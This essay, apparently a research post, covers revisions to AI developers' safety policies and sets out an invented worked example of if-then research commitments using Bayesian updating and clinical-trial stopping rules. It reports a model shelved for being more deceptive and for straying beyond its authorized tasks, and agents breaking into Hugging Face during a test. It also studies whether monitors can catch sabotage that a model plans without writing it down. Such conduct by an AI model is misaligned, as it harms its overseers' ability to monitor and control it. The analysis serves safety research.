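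A company can reduce this pressure by making the consequence less severe or by giving the decision to someone who doesn't bear it. Version 3.0 mostly does the first. Williams and Freund note that it requires outside review only for an extremely capable model whose public risk report Anthropic has heavily redacted. In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request a review at other times.

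### A research threshold that changed as models approached it

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how hard these revisions are to judge. Under version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model would cross the lower of two such thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued bad aims. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later, in version 3.0.

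Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so it did part of what the old rule would have required. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer commits to making an affirmative case. At the remaining threshold, making a strong argument for safety became a recommendation to the whole industry.

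That threshold was originally AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the progress of AI systems or the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified the former. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. AI must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

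Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with an example in which computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective computation grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two years at that rate would give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means gaining 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had on July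 15 posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's later estimate for October had a wide interval around 2. A threshold inside such an interval needs a rule for uncertain cases, written in advance. Anthropic had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. In August it treated a similar doubt as a reason to report that the threshold had not yet been reached.

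On November 2, in the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment and the published definition that Anthropic had already met it. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it filed an amendment saying that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that this rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's rate of progress.

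It makes sense for the new threshold to count expectations, because by the time benchmarks show an acceleration, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement, and Zinner notes that Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's public assessment.

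The declaration is some evidence for Anthropic's argument about incentives. Defenders of that argument could have predicted that the company would admit crossing a threshold more readily once the consequences were milder, and nine months after version 3.0 it did. But Anthropic may have made the declaration for legal reasons instead. A company selling shares can face legal trouble for leaving out an important risk, and Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the filing. Critics could also have predicted the declaration, because one that requires no pause is easy to make.

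### What replaced the promise to pause

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's main plans for this threshold are ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic checks of Claude's alignment, better internal attacks on its safeguards, and reports open to outside review. None of these requires it to stop training. It promises to delay only in particular circumstances, for example if it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether those circumstances hold.

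Williams and Freund explain that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended the exception to cases where a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic began from strict safeguards and could lower them if others didn't match them. It now begins from weaker ones and promises to raise them if others do better, or if it has a clear lead. On paper both policies depend on competitors, but the burden of proof has moved from Anthropic, which would have had to justify proceeding, to other people, who now have to show that it should stop.

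Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still think the promise was useful, because breaking it would have drawn public attention and keeping it would have been a convincing warning. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. Even so, they came to see the revision more favourably, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody expects a company to keep. Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he finds almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because Anthropic itself decides whether the argument it promises to make is good.

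The main replacement is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with dates, on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic completed its goal for testing safeguards on October 6, 2026, almost three months before the target date, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). In April it had completed a goal to launch unconventional security research by choosing two projects and starting work on them. These grades show that Anthropic is doing the work, but finishing early may also mean a goal was easy. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

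A roadmap also differs from an if-then commitment because it ties a task to a date, however quickly models improve. Anthropic could therefore meet every goal on time while its models advanced far beyond what the planners had in mind. An if-then commitment would have required more from the company as soon as its models improved.

The revision to version 3.0 has a mixed record on the four questions. Anthropic stated openly which parts of the old policy had failed, and the reports and roadmap are new obligations. The old escape clauses already contained a version of its collective action argument, so that argument was not new. But the revision removed the most demanding obligation shortly before it might have applied. It also seems unlikely that Anthropic would have made the same change if progress had stalled and the pause had looked irrelevant.

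On November 30, three weeks after declaring the threshold met, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and was not a response to a specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Gangwar adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. By the second question, the 14-day rule is a stricter revision because it forbids something Anthropic previously allowed itself. The policy did not require the six-week delay.

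IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic may also revise the policy to ensure that people always control the development of its most advanced models, which could add a prohibition. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is an if-then commitment in form, but its condition is a belief, and he doesn't name an observation that would lead Anthropic to that belief.

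### A standard that cost a company a release

A safety standard did stop a model release at OpenAI. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

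This standard was easier to keep than a promise to pause. It applied to one model, OpenAI could test for the faults directly, and the company could comply by waiting for a successor. Anthropic's old policy might have required it to stop for years while its competitors continued. The OpenAI case shows that a company can put a failed alignment test ahead of a release date, but not that it would accept a loss that large. A research group can apply this to its own thresholds by choosing consequences it could accept, such as ending one project or moving two people, and by naming someone outside the project to decide whether the threshold has been reached.

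## Writing the commitment: a worked example

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks. These commitments usually take effect when a model gains an ability. A research group also needs commitments that take effect when models fail, because a failure can make some of the group's work less useful.

People who disagree about AI can often accept the same commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that someone who thinks a dangerous ability is coming soon will expect the commitment to bring safeguards, while someone who thinks it is far off will expect the commitment to require little beyond testing. Similarly, researchers who expect today's models to stay ahead and researchers who expect another design to overtake them can agree on what a slowdown would change,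 since each group expects the evidence to support its view.

### The nine fields

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. In a group of ten safety researchers, eight study LLMs and two study other designs, such as systems that learn mostly by acting in simulated worlds. The group thinks there is an 80% chance that the first AI able to cause a catastrophe will be an LLM. In December 2026 they write down what would change if LLM progress slowed.

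| Field | What the group writes | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The first AI able to cause a catastrophe will be an LLM (80%) | Without a stated premise, nobody can say what a result counts against |
| Measure | LLMs' time horizon on long software and research tasks, and a broad index of their abilities | A single measure can stall while others rise |
| Elicitation standard | The strongest available models, two kinds of scaffolding, and a token budget at which scores have nearly stopped rising | Weak testing can look like a slowdown |
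| Threshold | On 1 December 2027, both measures have grown over the past year at less than a third of their 2025–26 rate; on 1 June 2027, only zero growth since December counts | People can argue about "slow" indefinitely |
| Likelihoods | The chance of meeting the threshold on either date is 10% if the premise is true and 40% if it is false | These numbers determine how far the belief should move |
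| Action | Three of the eight LLM researchers move to other designs within two months | A change of belief is useful only if it can change someone's work |
| Judge | Three outsiders who will neither gain nor lose staff | The eight have a reason to deny a slowdown, and the two have a reason to see one |
| Expiry condition | 31 December 2027, or the day another design matches LLMs on both measures | The 80% and the likelihoods will go out of date |
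| What will not count | One company's disappointing release, a saturated test, or a pause that companies or governments impose | These can slow the scores without showing a limit of LLMs |

The premise depends on what counts as an LLM. The group can borrow the definition in *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk if the first...*, which covers any AI that developers first train on large amounts of data, including language, and then improve with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. One commenter expected that there might be no clean answer to whether a system is a transformer. A definition based on training avoids that problem, and GPT-6 Astra would count as an LLM even if it has a looped design. One case that remains difficult is a model that gains most of its abilities by updating a memory bank. The post doesn't count it as an LLM, and the group should say whether it agrees.

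The 10% likelihood allows for the possibility that LLMs stall for a year and recover. The 40% is well below 100% because, as Byrnes argues, LLMs could keep improving on the tests and still lack an ability that the tests don't measure. A stall should still favour other designs, partly because it would remove one of the main obstacles to them. Shah and colleagues expect little investment in alternatives while the current approach keeps delivering progress.

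Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that if scaling stopped working, companies would be confused for only a few months before finding another method among the proposals they already have. If so, a group that waits a year for proof may find that the new method has already arrived. This is a good reason to keep two people on other designs from the start and to require the action within two months. It is also a reason to check in June, although checking twice creates its own problem.

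### Looking at the evidence more than once

Medical researchers face this problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and the investigators will declare a difference if they see a result that would occur only 5% of the time by chance. If they look once, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance as 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. It continues to rise towards 100% as the number of looks increases.

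Investigators therefore fix stricter boundaries before the trial. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains two common methods. Pocock's applies the same boundary at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very strict and relaxes as data accumulate. The table gives the standard values for four equally spaced looks. A difference between the treatments counts only if the chance of seeing one at least as large, if the treatments were equally good, is below the percentage shown.

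| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Overall chance of a false alarm | 13% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming method adds little to the required sample size, because its last boundary is almost the same as for a single look. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519. The ten researchers' threshold is also stricter at the early look. In June only a complete stall counts, but in December a severe slowdown is enough. They can't borrow the method's exact percentages, because model releases are few and irregular, unlike a steady stream of patients.

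A Bayesian who recalculates from all the data at every look doesn't need this correction, because the likelihood ratio of the full data doesn't depend on when anyone planned to stop. But the group's likelihoods are for a single event, meeting the threshold, which becomes more probable with each extra look. If the 10% and 40% had been estimates for one look, and four looks raised them to 25% and 60%, the belief in LLMs would fall to about 63% instead of 50%. The form therefore gives the chance of meeting the threshold on either date.

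Stopping a trial early also tends to exaggerate the estimated benefit, because trials stop early when the data are extreme. The US Food and Drug Administration explains this in its draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), and asks companies to report the early result alongside a later one that includes the data still arriving when the trial stopped. If the ten researchers see a stall in June, they should likewise expect some recovery by December and publish both figures.

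In many trials, an independent committee examines the early results and recommends whether to continue. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) advises against appointing members who have a financial interest in the outcome or are known for strong views on the treatment. Members should discuss hypothetical results with the trial's sponsor at the design stage. After that, they apply the plan and don't look for changes to make. Similarly, the three outsiders in the example would decide whether LLM progress has met the threshold, but couldn't rewrite it.

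### From a slowdown to a belief

The group currently puts the odds that LLMs will get there first at 4 to 1, or 80%. A slowdown is four times as likely if another design will get there first (40% against 10%), so seeing one would lower the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The absence of a slowdown is 1.5 times as likely if LLMs will get there first (90% against 60%), so it would raise the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. The group's probability of a slowdown is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, and the average of the two updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 80%, which matches the current belief.

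Now suppose the testers ignore the elicitation standard, and that when there is no real slowdown, their weak methods produce a false one 30% of the time. The chance of an apparent slowdown becomes

if LLMs get there first: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%

if another design does: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.6, so an apparent slowdown is weaker evidence and lowers the belief only to about 72%. The probability of seeing one would also rise from 16% to 41%.

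### From a belief to a division of work

To turn a belief into staff numbers, the group needs an assumption about how results grow with effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort adds about the same value. In *Areas of endeavour*, he imagines a field whose problems range from very easy to very hard, with about the same number at each order of magnitude of difficulty. Solving the problems at one level takes roughly ten times as much work as solving those at the level below, but the benefit is about the same.

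Let p be the belief that LLMs will get there first and x the number of researchers who study them. If neither programme helps the other, the expected value is

p × ln x + (1 − p) × ln(10 − x)

This is highest when an extra person would add as much to one programme as to the other, so p / x = (1 − p) / (10 − x). The solution is x = 10p, so the best split divides people between the programmes in the ratio p to 1 − p.

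| Observation | Belief in LLMs | Best split (LLMs and others) | Gain over staying at 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 8 and 2 | None |
| Slowdown, good elicitation | 50% | 5 and 5 | As good as 25% more staff |
| Slowdown, weak elicitation | 72% | About 7 and 3 | As good as 2% more staff |
| No slowdown | 86% | About 9 and 1 | Less than 1% |

The last column shows how much larger both programmes would have to be, at the old ratio, to produce the same gain. After a well-tested slowdown, moving three people helps as much as hiring two or three more. After a badly tested one, moving one person hardly helps, and moving three would be as harmful as losing about 8% of the staff. If there is no slowdown, the group can leave everyone in place.

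A group that distrusts its own 80% might prefer a rule that doesn't depend on it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares ways to divide computing power before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. It judges each by its worst regret, the most it could fall short of what would have been best in hindsight. In the example, the split with the smallest worst regret is always 5 and 5. That would protect the group from a badly mistaken belief, but no evidence could move anyone, so the group would have nothing to commit to.

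### When returns aren't logarithmic and work transfers

Returns may diminish faster or more slowly. If the value of an extra person falls in proportion to 1/xᵍ, where g = 1 gives logarithmic returns, the best split is

x / (10 − x) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/g)

In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulated fields, raising total effort from 200 to 1,000 units cut the value of further work to about a quarter, rather than the fifth that logarithmic returns predict. This corresponds to a g of about 0.86, which would change the group's split from 8 and 2 to 8.3 and 1.7. At a belief of 50%, the split is even whatever g is. The logarithmic approximation is less reliable early in a field, and work on other designs may be at that stage. If a useful team there needs at least four people, a split of 7 and 3 wastes the work of the three.

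Transfer between the programmes matters much more. Suppose that a share t of the work on LLMs would still be useful if another design got there first, but that nothing transfers in the other direction. The second term of the expected value becomes (1 − p) × ln(10 − x + tx), and the best number of LLM researchers is 10p / (1 − t), up to a maximum of ten.

| Share of LLM work that transfers | LLM researchers at 80% | At 72% | At 50% |
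|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 30% | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If half the work transfers, even a well-tested slowdown shouldn't make anyone switch to other research. Some kinds of work probably transfer that well. A commenter on *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk if the first...* points out that much of the work on controlling AI depends only on the AI being a computer program. Monitoring written reasoning transfers badly, so the people who do it should be the first to switch.

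The group's best allocation also depends on how many people elsewhere work on each problem. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that with logarithmic returns, the value of extra work on a problem is proportional to the probability of facing it divided by the total effort everyone will put into it. Suppose 900 people elsewhere study LLMs and 90 study other designs, and work on one doesn't transfer to the other. An extra LLM researcher is then worth 0.8 / 900 and an extra researcher on other designs 0.2 / 90, which is 2.5 times as much. All ten members of the group should therefore already be working on other designs, and a slowdown wouldn't change what they should work on.

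With 30% transfer, the 900 contribute as much to other designs as 270 specialists would, for a total of 360. The comparison becomes

LLM researcher: p / 900 + 0.3 × (1 − p) / 360

researcher on other designs: (1 − p) / 360

These are equal when p is about 64%. The group should study LLMs if its p is higher than that and other designs if it is lower. A slowdown moves p across this threshold if it is well tested but not if it is badly tested, so the group now has a threshold for its belief as well as for the scores. "The split follows the belief" is therefore a rule for the whole field, and a small group has to start from what everyone else is doing. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) argues similarly, without a formula, that a line of research is worthwhile if it covers reasonable assumptions that others neglect.

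Cotton-Barratt's own figures show the risk of trusting one model. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. By his colleagues' median estimates, the early case was only 0.22 times as likely, but it would receive a tenth as much total work, and today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it. Extra work on the early case was therefore 0.22 × 10 × 1.5 = 3.3 times as valuable. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, the ratio was only about 0.66. The estimates are old, but any group that tries only one formula could miss the same kind of reversal.

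### What it costs to move people

Researchers who change subject usually do less influential work at first. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that the impact of new work falls as scientists move further from their previous research, across fields, career stages and sources of funding. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switch less than average in their first 12 years or so, and more than average later. That might mean experienced people switch more successfully, or only that successful people have more freedom to switch.

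Suppose each person who moves is half as productive as a specialist for as long as the commitment matters. After a well-tested slowdown, and without transfer, the group should move two people instead of three. After a badly tested one, it should move someone only if that person would be at least 81% as productive as a specialist. Hiring specialists avoids this loss of productivity, so the group could change its action to "two people move, and the next vacancy goes to other designs."

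### The same form for other failures

The form also works for a failure to generalize. Suppose three people who monitor models' written reasoning are 60% sure that the latest model can't plan sabotage without writing the plan down. The measure is 200 planning tasks on natural and invented subjects, with written reasoning turned off. The threshold is zero successes, which would rule out a success rate above about 1.5% if the tasks are independent. The three give this result a 90% chance if the model lacks the ability and a 30% chance if it has it, so seeing zero successes would raise their confidence to about 82%.

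If the model fails every task, the group keeps relying on monitoring for that model only, and the commitment expires when the developer changes the design or training. If the model succeeds even once and the judge confirms it, the group adds a second safeguard immediately. Failures at trivia will not count, because they may have nothing to do with planning. Requiring less evidence to add a safeguard than to go without one has a precedent in medicine, where the FDA notes that investigators usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a commitment can take effect when a model comes near a dangerous ability, so one success on an easy version of the task could be enough to trigger the second safeguard.

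For an elicitation gap, the premise is about the testers. Suppose a group thinks there is a 20% chance that its methods are weak, meaning that its tests miss a lot of the model's ability. It asks an outside team to get more out of the same model, and sets the threshold at a gain of 15 percentage points. The group thinks a gain that large has a 50% chance of occurring if its methods are weak and a 5% chance if they are sound. Reaching the threshold would then raise the probability that the methods are weak to about 71%, and missing it would lower that probability to about 12%.

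After a large gain, the group would label its past findings that models couldn't do something as lower bounds on what the models can do, and repeat the tests its plans rely on. It would not conclude anything yet about models it hasn't retested. The outside team should use new tasks, since the Carnegie Endowment warns that memorizing similar problems can also make a model look more capable than it is.

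### Judging someone else's commitment

These questions are for a reader who has only the written commitment and the public record:

1. Could two strangers agree on whether the event has happened?
2. Does the commitment give the probability of the event both if the premise is true and if it is false?
3. How likely is the event overall? A threshold that almost nobody expects anyone to meet is a way of promising nothing.
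4. Would at least one possible result change what people work on?
5. Do the likelihoods allow for every look at the data?
6. What effort went into the tests, and who would notice if it was too little?
7. Does the size of the action allow for transfer, other groups' work and the cost of moving?
8. Would the judge lose anything by declaring the threshold met?
9. What happens on the day the commitment expires?
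10. Can readers compare the current version with every earlier one?

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* shows why precise wording matters. It lists commitments people might have written in 2020, including a pause if AI "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior", and argues that models have now met, or nearly met, every condition on the list. But "looks like" could cover anything from a chatbot's false statement to a planned deception, so two strangers could easily disagree about when the condition was met.

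*Silent Revision* (2026) provides a recent example for the last question on the list. It reproduces the list of changes to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic revised the risk tiers in March 2026, the threshold for automated AI research in June, and that threshold again in July. When the documents were collected for the study, Anthropic's website offered none of the three earlier versions. Visitors could learn that the threshold had changed, but not what it had been. A research group can avoid this by keeping every dated version online, with a sentence on the reason for each change.

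### The case against committing

A commitment can oblige a group to follow a rule that no longer makes sense. For example, a chip shortage might slow progress in 2027, and the ten researchers didn't list this among the things that won't count. The FDA faces a similar problem, so it treats rules for abandoning an unpromising trial as guidelines, because the decision may depend on information beyond the main result. It also wants the plan to say which factors could justify a departure. The group can let its judges grant an exception for a written reason, but it should still record how its belief changed. If it grants itself an exception every time, readers will be able to see that it has no commitment.

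People can also game the threshold. The eight LLM researchers might propose one so strict that it has a 1% chance of being met if their premise is true and a 4% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio would still be 4, so the form would look just as rigorous, but the chance of having to act would fall from 16% to 1.6%. Asking for the overall probability exposes this, and having the two sides write the threshold together makes it less likely. Developers may also train their models for a well-known test, which could hide a slowdown. The FDA allows trial sponsors to put some details of a rule in a confidential appendix, and a group could similarly have the judges keep some of its test tasks confidential until the result is in.

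Neither remedy helps with evidence that nobody foresaw, which may be the most important kind. Few groups would have listed a break-in at Hugging Face by agents that were taking a test. A commitment covers only the events it names, and the group has to use its judgment about everything else. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* recommends asking what the group would have promised if it had thought of the event, but its members already know what happened and will find it hard to answer fairly. The group would do better to describe the possible results to a few colleagues who haven't heard the news, and ask them for the likelihoods and what they would do in each case.
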